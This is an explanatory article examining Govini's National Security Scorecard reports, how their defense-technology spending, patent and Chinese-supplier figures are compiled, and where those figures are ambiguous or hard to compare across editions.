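# Govini's National Security Scorecard and its reports on critical technologies

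## What the reports are and how the figures are made

Govini is an American company that sells data software to the Pentagon. It also publishes an annual public report, the National Security Scorecard, on how much the US government spends on technologies such as AI, microelectronics and hypersonics (missiles and aircraft that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), and which companies get the money. Recent editions also count patents and suppliers, and mostly treat the subject as a competition with China.

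Govini was founded in 2011. Its main product is Ark, software that combines government records with commercial data about companies and their suppliers. Govini used Ark to build its recent scorecards, including the *2025 National Security Scorecard* (2025), so each edition also advertises the product. Readers have to fill in a form on Govini's website to download the full documents, and most of the figures in circulation come from press releases, interviews and briefings for reporters.

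### From contractor rankings to technology reports

The first editions were called the Federal Scorecard and were meant for government contractors. In the press release for the 2015 edition, Govini (2015) called itself a business intelligence provider to these companies. Lockheed Martin ranked first at the Air Force with $8.6 billion in contract revenue, and General Dynamics ranked first at the Navy with $9 billion. A firm hoping to sell to the State Department could learn that the department's contracts had grown by 25.2 percent in a year and that Accenture had moved up four places in the ranking there.

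The 2016 edition ranked 277 vendors across 24 agencies by revenue and "contract efficacy", Govini's own measure of how much work it takes to win a contract, according to the company's release, *Federal Spending Freefall Slows Despite Defense Cuts as Top Contractors Consolidate* (2016). Coin 'N Things ranked first at the Treasury. The release doesn't mention China, though it links the Navy's purchases to the US pivot to Asia. The scorecard came as a table tent, a folded card that stands on a desk, and Government Executive Media Group co-sponsored it, according to Government Executive's *Federal Contract Spending Shows Signs of a Possible Rebound* (2016). A year later the scorecard still covered agencies and their contractors, judging by Federal Times' *Federal acquisition scorecard shows which agencies are spending more in 2017* (2017).

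Govini called the 2016 edition its third annual ranking, which puts the first in 2014. Govini (2023) called the 2023 edition the tenth. These counts agree only if an edition came out every year, which is doubtful for 2018 and 2019 because the work Govini is known to have published in those years has other titles. A 2018 report, covered by SpaceNews, sorted federal spending on spacecraft and hypersonics. Govini also found a wide gap that year between the 100 largest defense companies and the leading American AI companies, according to Defense One's *US is losing AI edge to China, experts tell lawmakers* (2023). In 2019, Govini analyzed the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget. Its main estimate, reported by Inside Defense, was that money for modernization priorities had risen from $113 billion in fiscal 2016 to $155 billion in fiscal 2020. Govini may count some of this work as the missing scorecards.

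Govini returned to the old title for *The 2020 Federal Scorecard* (2020), which assessed the Pentagon's budget request against eight modernization priorities, and the *2021 Federal Scorecard* (2021), which sorted the entire next request into "elements of warfare". Govini first used the name National Security Scorecard in June 2022, for an edition on eleven critical technologies.

Govini also changed what it measured. In 2016 its founder, Eric Gillespie, recommended the scorecard because it showed money actually spent, whereas budgets show only what the government claims it will spend. The 2020 and 2021 editions covered budget requests, which are plans that Congress can alter. In 2022 Govini went back to awards. A ten-year trend that combines the editions therefore mixes plans with commitments.

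### From an award record to a total

The spending figures in the technology reports start from public records of awards. Each record lists the paying agency, the recipient, the amount the agency has legally committed (its "obligation") and a short description of the work. If a prime contractor, meaning a company that contracts directly with the government, subcontracts part of the work, the record of the prime contract still shows the full amount under the prime contractor's name.

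The defense technology outlet C4ISRNET reported that Govini used data on both grants and prime contracts for the 2022 edition. Grants fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the standard rules for government procurement. So do "other transaction" agreements, flexible deals that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. Universities and young technology firms get much of their government money through these non-FAR awards, so counting only ordinary contracts will miss some of the research that matters most to a report on new technology. Govini offered *The 2022 National Security Scorecard* (2022) partly as a guide to which "spending pathways" agencies use.

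Budget documents are messier. Govini's chief executive, Tara Murphy Dougherty, told Federal News Network in an interview about the 2020 edition that some of the material comes in spreadsheets and some only as prose in PDF files, which software has to parse before anyone can add up the figures.

Federal records have no category for "deep learning", so Govini draws up a taxonomy of technologies, segments and sub-segments and assigns each award a place in it. According to C4ISRNET, the 2022 edition used supervised machine learning and natural language processing to do this. In supervised learning, people label a sample of cases by hand, and a program learns which features go with which label and then labels the rest. Here the features are mostly words, and the words in contract records can be vague. "Engineering services" might mean almost anything. A description that mentions simulation might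 concern a flight trainer or a model of an enemy missile, and whoever labeled the sample decided whether either counts as AI.

After the sorting, Govini adds up the obligations in each sub-segment for each fiscal year. Broad contracts complicate this step because a single award for a translation system on a cloud platform belongs in at least two sub-segments.

Govini's figures exclude classified work. Dougherty played this down in the 2020 interview, calling the classified budget a relatively modest part of federal spending. That may be true overall, but the classified share may be much larger for a particular technology. Govini's 2018 report on space and hypersonics found only $1.5 billion of hypersonics contracts over seven fiscal years, or 1.8 percent of the $83 billion total, and SpaceNews pointed out that the Pentagon keeps much of its hypersonics investment in the classified budget.

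The later editions add a step. For *The 2023 National Security Scorecard* (2023), Govini used Ark to examine each technology's supply chain, foreign influence and science as well as spending. This brings in Tier 1 suppliers, the companies that supply a prime contractor directly, though Govini's press release describes them more loosely as firms that supply "defense vendors and subcontractors". Linking these suppliers to contract records requires matching company names, including those of subsidiaries, across databases. A record that one firm supplies another does not by itself show which part ends up in which weapon.

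The patent counts in Breaking Defense's *US risks ‘weakness and dependence’ as it falls behind China* (2023) are for whole countries, while the spending figures beside them cover only the US government. Dougherty had conceded to C4ISRNET the year before that some Chinese spending figures similarly cover the entire economy, and that comparing them with US government figures is a bit of an "apples to oranges" exercise.

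### A worked example: AI, big data and cloud in 2017

*Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Cloud Taxonomy*, an early technology report that Govini published in December 2017, gives enough detail for an outsider to recalculate its figures. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense who later became Govini's chairman, wrote the foreword. He had helped launch the Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 Pentagon plan to regain a military lead over Russia and China through AI and autonomous systems. The report was meant to test whether the Pentagon was funding that plan.

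The taxonomy has three categories, seven segments and 25 sub-segments. AI and big data each have three segments and 11 sub-segments, and cloud has one segment with three sub-segments. Together the three categories totaled $7.4 billion in fiscal 2017, up 32.4 percent from $5.6 billion in fiscal 2012. Big data accounted for 47.9 percent of the money, AI for 33 percent and cloud for 19.1 percent. *Defense Acquisition Trends 2019* (2019), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts all defense contract obligations in fiscal 2017 at $331.1 billion, so the three categories made up a little over 2 percent.

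These are the AI sub-segments:

| Segment | Sub-segment | Fiscal 2017, $ million | Average growth per year since fiscal 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Systems | Virtual reality | 557.5 | 14.3% |
| AI Systems | Computer vision | 492.3 | 19.0% |
| AI Systems | Virtual agents | 98.3 | 16.9% |
| Learning & Intelligence | Modeling and simulation | 298.2 | 13.7% |
| Learning & Intelligence | Deep learning | 238.1 | 14.9% |
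| Learning & Intelligence | Machine learning | 195.5 | 14.3% |
| Learning & Intelligence | Natural language processing | 82.9 | 16.8% |
| Learning & Intelligence | Data mining | 48.0 | 4.4% |
| Advanced Computing | Supercomputing | 258.4 | 9.7% |
| Advanced Computing | Neuromorphic engineering (chips modeled on the brain) | 97.8 | 13.7% |
| Advanced Computing | Quantum computing | 68.8 | 16.8% |
| | **Total** | **2,435.8** | **14.5%** |

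The Pentagon spent about $2.4 billion on AI if everything in the table counts as AI. The largest item is virtual reality, which Govini describes as mostly battle simulation and training. Govini includes it because the leading suppliers of such training "are seeking to integrate AI with their solutions if they have not already", which suggests that some of these contracts had no AI in them. It includes supercomputers because AI needs computing power, but many other things the Pentagon does need it too.

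Without virtual reality and supercomputing, the total from the same records falls to $1.62 billion. Also excluding the quantum and neuromorphic work and modeling and simulation, where Govini put Northrop Grumman's software models of missile threats, leaves $1.16 billion. Deep learning, machine learning and language processing, which Govini describes in its conclusion as the most critical part of their segment, come to $517 million, about a fifth of the headline figure.

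Even the narrow labels are less reliable than they seem. Govini defines deep learning as "mimicking cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving", which describes AI in general; the term normally refers to neural networks with many layers. The report also links each sub-segment to a saved search on Govini's platform, and the deep learning link leads to a search named "Artificial Intelligence". The $238.1 million seems to cover contracts that mention AI in general terms, and somebody seems to have changed the label afterwards.

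In his foreword, Work wrote that the Pentagon's new research chief might find a different taxonomy more useful, and that Govini's platform could regroup the data to suit. Govini later did regroup the data, and its 2023 scorecard treats supercomputing as a technology area separate from AI. Work also warned that the figures cover only unclassified contracts and so give "only part of the story", but he still thought them a clear indicator of how serious the Pentagon was. They are a reasonable guide to the rough level of effort but a weaker one to trends, because a program that moves into the classified budget looks the same in these data as one that ended.

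The 25 amounts add up to $7,375 million, which matches the headline figure of $7.4 billion. In its one-paragraph note on method, Govini allows a broad contract to appear under several categories but gives no rule for dividing its value between them. If Govini entered the full value each time, the total counts some dollars more than once. The note also gives no error rate for the sorting.

The figures for the last year in the series are also estimates, based on public data available through October 2017. This matters most for Advanced Computing, where Govini shows spending rising 85.9 percent in that year, from $228.5 million to $424.9 million, largely because of supercomputers.

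The growth rates are more reliable, but they are easy to misread. They are compound annual rates, meaning the steady yearly increase that would take spending from its 2012 level to its 2017 level. At 14.5 percent a year, AI spending nearly doubled in five years, which would account for about two thirds of the total $1.8 billion increase. This is consistent with the statement in Nextgov's *Pentagon boosts emerging tech spend* that AI made up most of the rise. But Govini often omits the word "annual" and writes that computer vision grew "by 19 percent to $492.3 million". Amber Corrin's article *DoD spent $7.4 billion on big data, AI and the cloud* therefore reported that computer vision grew by 19 percent between 2012 and 2017, when the real increase was about 139 percent. The article also gives cloud spending as $1.4 million instead of $1.4 billion, an error copied from Govini's list of key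 findings.

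## The 2022 and 2023 reports on spending, patents and China

In 2017 Govini itself chose which technologies to count, but for the 2022 scorecard it started from an official list. The Department of Defense's *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022), a February 1 memo from its research and engineering office, named 14 "critical technology areas." Four were emerging fields, such as quantum science and biotechnology. Seven, including AI, microelectronics and space, already had active commercial markets that the Pentagon could buy from. The other three were mainly military: hypersonics, directed energy (laser and microwave weapons), and integrated sensing and cyber.

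Dougherty told Federal News Network in 2022 that Govini had turned these 14 areas into 11. Its press release and interviews mention nine technologies that match the Pentagon's list one for one: AI, microelectronics, space, renewable energy, advanced materials, hypersonics, biotechnology, directed energy and quantum science. That leaves five Pentagon areas and two Govini ones. Judging by the names in the 2023 edition, "Advanced Communications" probably combines future wireless networks with the Pentagon's "integrated network systems-of-systems", and "Super Computing & User Interfaces" probably combines advanced computing with human-machine interfaces. That would leave sensing and cyber without an area of its own.

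Dougherty pointed out that national security leaders, not just Govini, had called these technologies vital. Govini still decided which contracts belonged in each area.

### What the 2022 edition found

Federal spending on the 11 areas rose from $60.7 billion in fiscal 2017 to $117.2 billion in fiscal 2021, according to Breaking Defense's *The US isn’t investing nearly enough in critical tech to outpace China* (2022). AI, which Govini groups with machine learning and autonomy, received $50 billion over the five years, including $12 billion in fiscal 2021. These sums are much larger than the $2.4 billion in Govini's earlier report for 2017, partly because they cover the whole government and not only the Pentagon. The AI category was also wider. Its largest increase came in "data at scale", meaning the storage, collection and merging of data, which seems similar to what Govini called big data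 in 2017.

Dougherty said in the Federal News Network interview that quantum science received $1.7 billion over the five years, which she called minuscule next to the research budget. She was right about the proportion. The federal government obligated about $180 billion for research and development in fiscal 2021 alone, according to GAO, Congress's auditor, so quantum's average of $340 million a year is roughly 0.2 percent of that. Dougherty acknowledged that it is harder to say whether this is too little.

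Space was the only area where spending didn't grow. Dougherty called it the best example of the gap between rhetoric and reality, but she also thought competition among commercial launch companies had probably lowered prices, since spending on launch vehicles fell by 8.5 percent. Spending would fall whether the government paid less per launch or lost interest and bought fewer launches, so spending records alone don't show which explanation is right.

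Govini's public findings on hypersonics and microelectronics give little detail. In its press release, Govini described American hypersonics spending as low compared with China's but gave no amount for either country. For comparison, GAO identified 70 American efforts to develop hypersonic weapons and related technology, with an estimated cost of almost $15 billion from fiscal 2015 through 2024. That averages about $1.5 billion a year, as much as Govini's 2018 report found in seven years of public contracts. Growth in the later years must explain some of the difference, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a search of public contracts misses a good deal of spending. Dougherty said only that the microelectronics industry hadn't received much federal investment in five years.

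Dougherty also didn't give the overall share of spending that went through non-FAR awards. The share was very small in directed energy, and she agreed with her interviewer, Tom Temin, that most of the spending went through standard contracts. She wanted the government to use the flexible routes more, and mentioned that she had an interest in this because she runs a venture-backed company that has to sell through the procurement system.

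Govini's vice president of strategy, Billy Fabian, said in another Federal News Network interview that only 4 percent of the vendors in these technologies had venture capital or private equity backing. He considered this small for what may be the most innovative part of the economy. But the figure is a share of vendors, not dollars, and it means little unless one knows how many such companies make anything the government could use. Temin raised roughly this objection, joking that most venture-backed companies might be working on food delivery. It is more informative that, as Dougherty reported, the number of companies entering the defense market for the first time was falling, despite all the incubators and innovation offices meant to attract them.

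### The pandemic in the total

Spending nearly doubled mostly because of COVID-19. In fiscal 2021, civilian agencies spent nearly $40 billion on biotechnology and the Army spent more than $20 billion, according to Breaking Defense. Together that is about $60 billion, which is half of the $117.2 billion total and almost as much as all 11 areas received in 2017.

The scorecard itself called the size of the increase somewhat misleading, according to C4ISRNET's *US must invest in emerging tech to keep pace with China* (2022), and Dougherty said that biotechnology made up the vast majority of it. When Temin asked her whether everything else had grown at roughly the rate of the federal budget, she answered, "Exactly." Fabian called it "steady growth," well short of doubling.

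Without biotechnology's 2017 figure, we can't calculate exactly how much the other ten areas grew, but an example shows the scale. If they grew by a fifth in four years, to about $57 billion in 2021, they would have started at about $48 billion, and biotechnology at $13 billion. Biotechnology would then account for $47 billion of the $56.5 billion rise, or more than four fifths. The comparison with the federal budget is loose in any case, since pandemic relief also increased the budget.

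Pandemic spending also distorts the ranking of the military services. The Army appeared to spend the most on critical technologies, but about $30 billion of its total went to fighting the pandemic. Dougherty told C4ISRNET that without that sum, the Army spent about as much as the other services.

### Is China spending more?

Govini's headline claim in 2022 was that the US was spending too little to keep up with China, but its press release contains no Chinese figure to support this. Dougherty said, also without a number, that American spending on quantum was "certainly not" keeping pace. Her warning about Chinese figures that cover the whole economy applies here as well.

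The Washington think tank ITIF (2022) put federal spending on core semiconductor research at $1.7 billion in 2019 and private American spending at about $40 billion. Comparing the federal figure alone with a Chinese total that included companies would understate the American effort by a factor of nearly 25. Chips are an extreme case because the industry is so large and profitable. The error would be much smaller in hypersonics, where the government is almost the only customer.

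The claim appeared again in 2023, still without figures. Defense One reported that Work told reporters "the Chinese are outspending us" and, a moment later, that China would be able to outspend the US if it chose to. The second claim is milder and easier to defend.

Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI, told Congress that week that China's military spends between 1 and 2 percent of its budget on AI and the Pentagon between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. The American budget is much larger, so a tenfold gap in shares is a smaller gap in dollars. With a Pentagon budget of around $800 billion, Wang's American share comes to at most $1.6 billion, which is less than Govini had counted for 2017. Estimates of American spending differ this much even though the contracts are open to search, so percentages alone don't support a confident comparison with China.

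### The 2023 edition and the growth of AI spending

Govini published the next scorecard on July 17, 2023. It covered 12 areas, on which the government had spent nearly $200 billion in fiscal 2022, according to Defense News' *US falling behind China in tech advancements, Govini report finds* (2023). Biotechnology again received the most, $81.3 billion. Govini also reported that federal programs in all 12 areas depended on Chinese suppliers. Spending on nuclear warheads had risen by 57 percent in a year, mainly because of the production of pits, the warheads' plutonium cores. Over five years, spending had fallen slightly in space and advanced communications and risen in the other ten areas.

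In its press release, Govini reported that federal spending on AI had grown by less than 10 percent over the past five years, and contrasted this "incremental approach" with China's commitment. That would be very slow growth for the period. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2022 edition, which put AI spending at $12 billion in the last year it covered and $50 billion over five years. If spending grew steadily, those figures imply growth of about 10 percent *a year*, or nearly 50 percent from the first year to the last.

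The biotechnology figures raise the same doubt. Breaking Defense reported a 35.4 percent increase from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022 and a total of $251.6 billion. If 35.4 percent were the increase over the whole period, spending would have started at $60 billion in 2018, and only $110 billion would be left for the three years in between. But the 2022 edition had about $60 billion in fiscal 2021 alone, so 2019 and 2020 would have averaged just $25 billion, less than half the supposed level before the pandemic. As an annual rate, the figure works. Spending that starts at $24 billion and grows by 35.4 percent a year reaches $81.3 billion in 2022 and adds up to $243 billion. (The last year's growth, from about $60 billion to $81.3 billion, also happens to be around 35 percent.)

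So the AI figure may well be an annual rate too, with the word "annual" left out, as it often was in the 2017 report. In that case AI spending could have grown by as much as 46 percent over the period, and the contrast with China would be much weaker. The yearly amounts in the full scorecard should show whether the rate is annual.

### Patents

Govini counted more granted patents for China than for the US in all 12 areas in 2022. In AI, the US had 200,000 patents and China had more than 350,000. Defense News reported that American grants had been declining in every sub-segment except nuclear modernization, while the Chinese total kept rising.

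Breaking Defense wrote that AI patents in the scorecard had increased by 18.3 percent from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022, but didn't say whose patents. The figure doesn't appear in Govini's original press release, where the only five-year growth figure for AI is for spending. It is unlikely to describe American patents if those were falling. It could cover Chinese patents, both countries' patents combined, or patents worldwide, and it could be another annual rate rather than the total increase. It shouldn't be quoted as the growth of either country's patents until someone checks it against the full document.

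Work told reporters that the patent counts worried him. He called patents "a leading indicator of technological dominance in the future" because later discoveries build on today's inventions. Govini's release also raised the concern that American companies might come to rely on Chinese ones for intellectual property.

Govini's five-year patent totals are plausible for both the US and China, and the gap between the two countries has since widened. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model on hand-labeled patents and ran it on both countries' patent records. China passed the US in yearly AI patents around 2020 and granted 183,302 in 2023, against 48,197 in the US, according to *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a summary of the study by SCCEI, a Stanford research center.

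A patent applies only in the territory of the office that grants it, so anyone in the US can freely use an invention patented only in China. This weakens Govini's commercial worry, which would need a count of Chinese-owned patents granted in the US. International applications are a better test than domestic patents, because applicants have to think an invention is worth protecting abroad. China leads in these too, but by about a quarter, compared with nearly four to one in domestic AI patents. Its inventors filed roughly 68,600 international applications in 2022, according to Axios' *Patent applications from Chinese inventors pass U.S. for first time* (2024), and some 14,000 more than American inventors in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US battle, quietly but fiercely, on yet another tech front*. These international figures cover all technologies, not just AI.

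Patent totals also depend on how patents are counted. If a company patents one invention in five countries, a raw count can include all five patents. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science, counts only the first patent granted for each invention and divides the credit according to where the inventors live. Govini's release gives no counting rule.

Critics have long accused China of rewarding the quantity of patents over their quality and of subsidizing applicants heavily, though the South China Morning Post reported that the country was cutting back on substandard filings. Subsidies give applicants a reason to file for trivial inventions, and patent counts leave out valuable methods that companies keep secret.

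Fang and colleagues tested whether the Chinese boom consists mostly of low-value patents. They measured how much a listed company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, adjusted for movements in the wider market. In both China and the United States, investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents. Private Chinese firms also heavily cited patents from universities and state-owned companies, which they would be unlikely to do if those patents were worthless. These findings are good evidence that subsidies don't explain the whole boom. But the share-price test compares AI patents with other patents within each country, so it can't show that a Chinese AI patent is worth as much as an American one.

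Citations between the two countries also complicate Work's argument. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American work than Americans do on Chinese work, so a country can apparently lead by a wide margin in patents and still be learning from the one behind it. Work might answer that patents are a leading indicator, so patent counts should shift before the technological frontier does. That's possible, but the counts alone can't confirm it. They are still worth taking seriously because they show that China has a large and growing body of AI inventors.

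### Why the editions are hard to compare

Between the two scorecards, reported spending on critical technologies rose from $117.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to nearly $200 billion in fiscal 2022. Biotechnology accounts for only about $21 billion of the increase. Spending in the other areas would have had to double in a year, from about $57 billion to almost $119 billion, and nothing in the coverage of either edition suggests that it did. Govini more likely changed what it counted. The 2023 list includes nuclear modernization and advanced manufacturing, which are not among the Pentagon's 14 areas, and it has no quantum area.

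The table matches the lists by name and description. The last column shows the Pentagon's November 2025 revision, which cut the 14 areas to six (McKenzie, 2025, *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*).

| Pentagon, February 2022 | Govini, 2023 | Pentagon, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Biotechnology | Biomanufacturing |
| Quantum science | None | Quantum and battlefield information dominance |
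| Future wireless | Advanced communications | Quantum and battlefield information dominance |
| Integrated networks | Advanced communications | None |
| Advanced materials | Advanced materials | None |
| AI and autonomy | AI, machine learning and autonomy | Applied AI |
| Microelectronics | Microelectronics | None |
| Space | Space | None |
| Renewable energy | Renewable energy | None |
| Advanced computing and software | Supercomputing and user interfaces | None |
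| Human-machine interfaces | Supercomputing and user interfaces | None |
| Directed energy | Directed energy | Scaled directed energy |
| Hypersonics | Hypersonics | Scaled hypersonics |
| Integrated sensing and cyber | None | Quantum and battlefield information dominance |
| None | Nuclear modernization | None |
| None | Advanced manufacturing | None |
| None | None | Contested logistics |

Govini's treatment of quantum technology has changed the most. In 2017 it counted quantum computing as part of AI. In 2022 it gave quantum science a separate total and warned that limited investment could let China take the lead in quantum computing. In 2023 quantum was missing from the list of areas. Govini may have moved the contracts into supercomputing or communications, or left them out. Either way, readers can't use the 2023 list to check whether the government responded to the warning. The Pentagon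 remained interested in quantum, one of the few fields it kept when it cut its list of critical technologies in 2025.

The patent results are also hard to compare across years because the number of areas changed. China led in all 12 areas in 2023 and in 13 of 15 in 2024, according to Govini (2024). The US may have caught up in two areas, or Govini may have added two in which the US was already ahead.

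Trends within a single edition are more reliable because Govini applies one set of categories to all five years. It could also recalculate the older years each time it changes the categories.

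## The reports since 2024 on weapon parts and Chinese suppliers

The 2022 and 2023 scorecards mostly compared the money and patents of the two countries. Govini then turned to whether the US could get the parts it needs to build and repair weapons during a war with China. Jeb Nadaner, Govini's senior vice president of government affairs and a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, argued for this change in *Numbers Matter*, a paper on production capacity. The paper is undated, but Nadaner's notes cite web pages he consulted on December 19, 2023, and he expected a longer version to appear in a book in 2024, so Govini probably published it around the start of that year.

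Nadaner thinks defense analysts pay too much attention to innovation and too little to factories. When Russia invaded Ukraine, the US was making 14,000 to 15,000 artillery shells a month. Ukraine later fired 6,000 to 7,000 a day, so a month's production would have lasted a little over two days. He wanted the Pentagon to "quintuple" its purchases of medium- and long-range missiles, from about 800 a year to 3,200. That is a fourfold increase, and elsewhere in the paper he counts about 1,060 such missiles in the fiscal 2023 budget, which would make it threefold. He also recommended that every acquisition manager have AI-enabled software, which Govini sells.

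### What "depend" means

According to Nadaner, more than 40 percent of the semiconductors that sustain the Pentagon's weapons and infrastructure "depend on Chinese suppliers", and US dependence on China for electronics rose by 600 percent between 2014 and 2022. He credits both figures to Ark and refers to charts, but none of his 14 endnotes explains how the figures were calculated, and he never defines "depend".

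A chip might depend on a Chinese supplier because it was made in China, because it was made in America but packaged in China, or because its maker buys gallium from a Chinese company. Nadaner's wording best fits a loose meaning, since he also describes Chinese suppliers as "inextricably linked" to the supply chains of the B-2 bomber and the Patriot missile. In that sense, 40 percent is unsurprising. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025) cites Pentagon estimates that 88 percent of all microelectronics production and 98 percent of assembly, packaging and testing take place overseas, mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and China. It would be extraordinary if Chinese factories made 40 percent of the chips in American weapons, and nothing in Nadaner's text supports that reading. It's also unclear whether the 40 percent refers to types of chips, individual chips or dollars.

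The electronics figure is probably a count of companies, because Nadaner introduces it by saying that the "level of Chinese suppliers" in US supply chains quadrupled between 2005 and 2020 and grew faster in electronics. A 600 percent increase means seven times as many, or about 28 percent more each year, compared with about 10 percent for suppliers overall. Such a count rises when American companies buy more from China, but also when they spread the same purchases over more firms or when the databases behind Ark get better at finding Chinese firms. Nadaner doesn't give the starting number, so readers can't tell how many suppliers were added.

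### The 2024 edition: AI research and seven weapons

The 2024 scorecard was still organized by technology and showed China ahead in patents in 13 of its 15 areas. Govini (2024) divided AI into 12 subcategories, such as generative AI and natural language processing, and reported that in nine of them more than 65 percent of spending was "stuck in research and development". In its press release, the company called this an overreliance on research at the expense of production-ready AI.

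Spending records can make AI look less widely used than it is. High research spending may include money for AI that is already in use, because a research contract can pay for improvements to software that soldiers already have. The Pentagon also has a pilot scheme under which some programs develop, buy and maintain software from a single research account. In addition, the military buys AI as part of other products. When the Air Force buys a drone that can recognize targets, the contract record may list only a drone, and a search for AI spending would then miss it.

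Some of the subcategories were also very new. ChatGPT was about a year and a half old when the scorecard came out, so one would expect most generative AI money to go to research. The figures are reasonable evidence that the Pentagon wasn't yet buying many finished AI products under that name. To show that the technology was stuck, Govini would have to track how many individual projects moved from research to regular purchases, and how long they took.

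The 2024 edition also examined the parts of seven weapons: the Armored Multi-Purpose Vehicle, the Hawk family of helicopters, Virginia-class submarines, Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, Minuteman III nuclear missiles, the B-21 bomber and the F-35 fighter. Govini reported that most of the parts in each presented an "acquisition risk", for example because only one company makes the part or replacements take a long time to arrive.

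The causes probably differ by weapon. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970, and some companies that made its parts have since closed or moved on to other work. The B-21 is so new that few companies have ever made its parts. Much about the B-21 is also secret, so it is hard to judge how complete Govini's list of its parts could be.

### Chinese companies among the suppliers

Govini sorted the data in its 2025 scorecard into nine military missions instead of technology areas. This makes the results more useful to someone who runs a missile program, but readers can't follow AI or microelectronics from the earlier editions into this one. Govini doesn't appear to have published a scorecard in 2026.

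In all nine missions, most of the prime contractors' direct, or Tier 1, suppliers were foreign in 2024, and China had more of them than any other foreign country, according to Breaking Defense's *Nearly one in 10 ‘Tier 1’ subcontractors to defense primes are Chinese*. The table also draws on The Week's *US military supply chain has a Chinese problem* (2025) and EurAsian Times' *U.S. “Dangerously Unprepared” For War With China Despite Trillion Dollar Defense Budget*. C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence.

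| Mission | Chinese share of Tier 1 suppliers, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Missile defense | 11.1% |
| Missiles and munitions | 10.6% |
| Ground | 10.2% |
| Maritime | 10.1% |
| Mission support | 9.0% |
| Aviation | 8.5% |
| Space | 8% |
| Nuclear | 7.8% |
| C4I | Between 8% and 11.1% |

Govini gave no overall figure. Breaking Defense added up the figures for the nine missions and calculated that 9.3 percent of the suppliers were Chinese, 36.7 percent American, 35.1 percent from allied countries and 17.9 percent from neutral ones, mainly India. The remaining 1 percent came from other adversaries, such as Russia. This sum may count many companies more than once, because a company that supplies both aviation and missile defense would appear in both lists.

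Judging by the nuclear figures, Govini seems to use a broad definition of a supplier. EurAsian Times reported 534 Chinese suppliers in the nuclear mission, and if they make up 7.8 percent, the whole list has about 6,800 companies. More than 500 Chinese companies are unlikely to be selling parts directly to the builders of American nuclear weapon systems for use in those systems. But many defense contractors also make civilian products. Boeing, for example, maintains Minuteman III missiles and builds airliners with some Chinese parts. If Ark links suppliers to a contractor as a whole rather than to a particular contract, a Chinese maker of airliner parts could count as a Tier 1 supplier to the nuclear mission.

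The Pentagon's own data also suggest that it and Govini count different things. In 2023 the Pentagon began asking the offices that run its weapon programs to name their prime contractors and the next two tiers of suppliers. GAO reported that this effort had information on 732 weapon systems and programs, and that officials had generally found no foreign dependencies they didn't already know about. For the MQ-9 Reaper drone, the Pentagon identified three tiers of suppliers, mainly in the US, with some in Europe. A separate, deeper study then found Chinese involvement further down the chain. By Govini's count, however, Chinese companies make up nearly a tenth of direct suppliers.

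Even an accurate count of suppliers doesn't show how much the Pentagon buys from them or how badly it needs their products. Suppose two missile makers each have 100 suppliers and spend $100 million a year on parts. The first has ten Chinese suppliers, each of which sells it $50,000 worth of ordinary brackets and cables. They make up 10 percent of its suppliers but only 0.5 percent of its spending, and it could replace all ten fairly quickly. The second has one Chinese supplier, which sells it $200,000 worth of magnets that no one else makes. Its Chinese share is 1 percent of suppliers and 0.2 percent of spending, but it can't finish a missile without the magnets.

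When she presented the scorecard, Dougherty similarly told reporters that she wasn't sure removing China from the supply chain entirely was the right goal, and preferred "dissecting these platforms into what's critical and what's not". Breaking Defense noted that this would take a far more detailed analysis than the scorecard. It would also make the percentages in the table less important, because a program could reduce its Chinese share by replacing the suppliers that are easy to replace while keeping a critical one.

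Chinese materials can also end up in weapons through companies from other countries. For example, a Japanese company that makes radar components with Chinese gallium counts as an allied supplier in the Tier 1 figures, but a Chinese export ban could still stop its production. The 2025 scorecard therefore counts how many weapons in each mission rely on critical minerals that come mostly from China. Govini published a separate report on the subject, *From Rock to Rocket*, after China extended its export controls to tungsten and tellurium.

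The scorecard also covers the prime contractors. The ten largest vendors received 77 percent of the Navy's contract dollars, 73 percent of the Air Force's and 60 percent of the Army's, according to EurAsian Times. Dougherty said that startups such as Anduril had won mostly research awards and demonstrations, and no major production contracts. A year later, CSIS found that roughly 10,000 new firms had entered the defense market in two years, and that "nontraditional" companies had received more than $120 billion in fiscal 2025, as Peck (2026) reported in *US industrial base is becoming stronger for wartime production, study finds*. Thousands of small companies can share a small part of the budget, so the number of new firms doesn't contradict Govini's findings. The $120 billion is better evidence that the market is opening up, but the strength of that evidence depends on which companies CSIS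 counted as nontraditional.

### Parts with risk factors

The 2025 edition also evaluated individual parts. Nearly half of them had at least one "significant risk factor", such as a long lead time, poor supplier availability or reliance on a foreign source, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Materiel Readiness ‘In Precarious Position,’ Govini Scorecard Says*. In each of the nine missions, between 7 and 13 percent of parts had two or more such factors.

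Only some of these risks involve China. A part may be on the list because its one American manufacturer is a small shop with old machines and an aging workforce, a problem Dougherty described to reporters. A flagged part is also not necessarily about to run out. A two-year wait for a new pump matters much less if the Navy has a five-year supply in a warehouse.

Govini called the parts with several risk factors the more alarming finding, but some overlap would occur by chance. If there were three equally common, unrelated risk factors, each would have to affect about a fifth of all parts for half of them to have at least one. About 11 percent of parts would then have two or more, which is well within Govini's range. This is only a rough check, since the real list of factors may be longer and some are surely more common than others. Still, the published figures don't show that risks cluster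 in the same parts. Parts with several risk factors may nonetheless be the sensible ones to fix first.

Breaking Defense concluded that almost any ship, aircraft or combat vehicle must have several parts at risk. This is true, but it follows almost entirely from the number of parts. Suppose each part has a 50 percent chance of a risk factor, independently of the others. A device with ten parts would then have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having none at risk. Even if the chance for each part were only 7 percent, a weapon with 100 parts would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of having none at risk.

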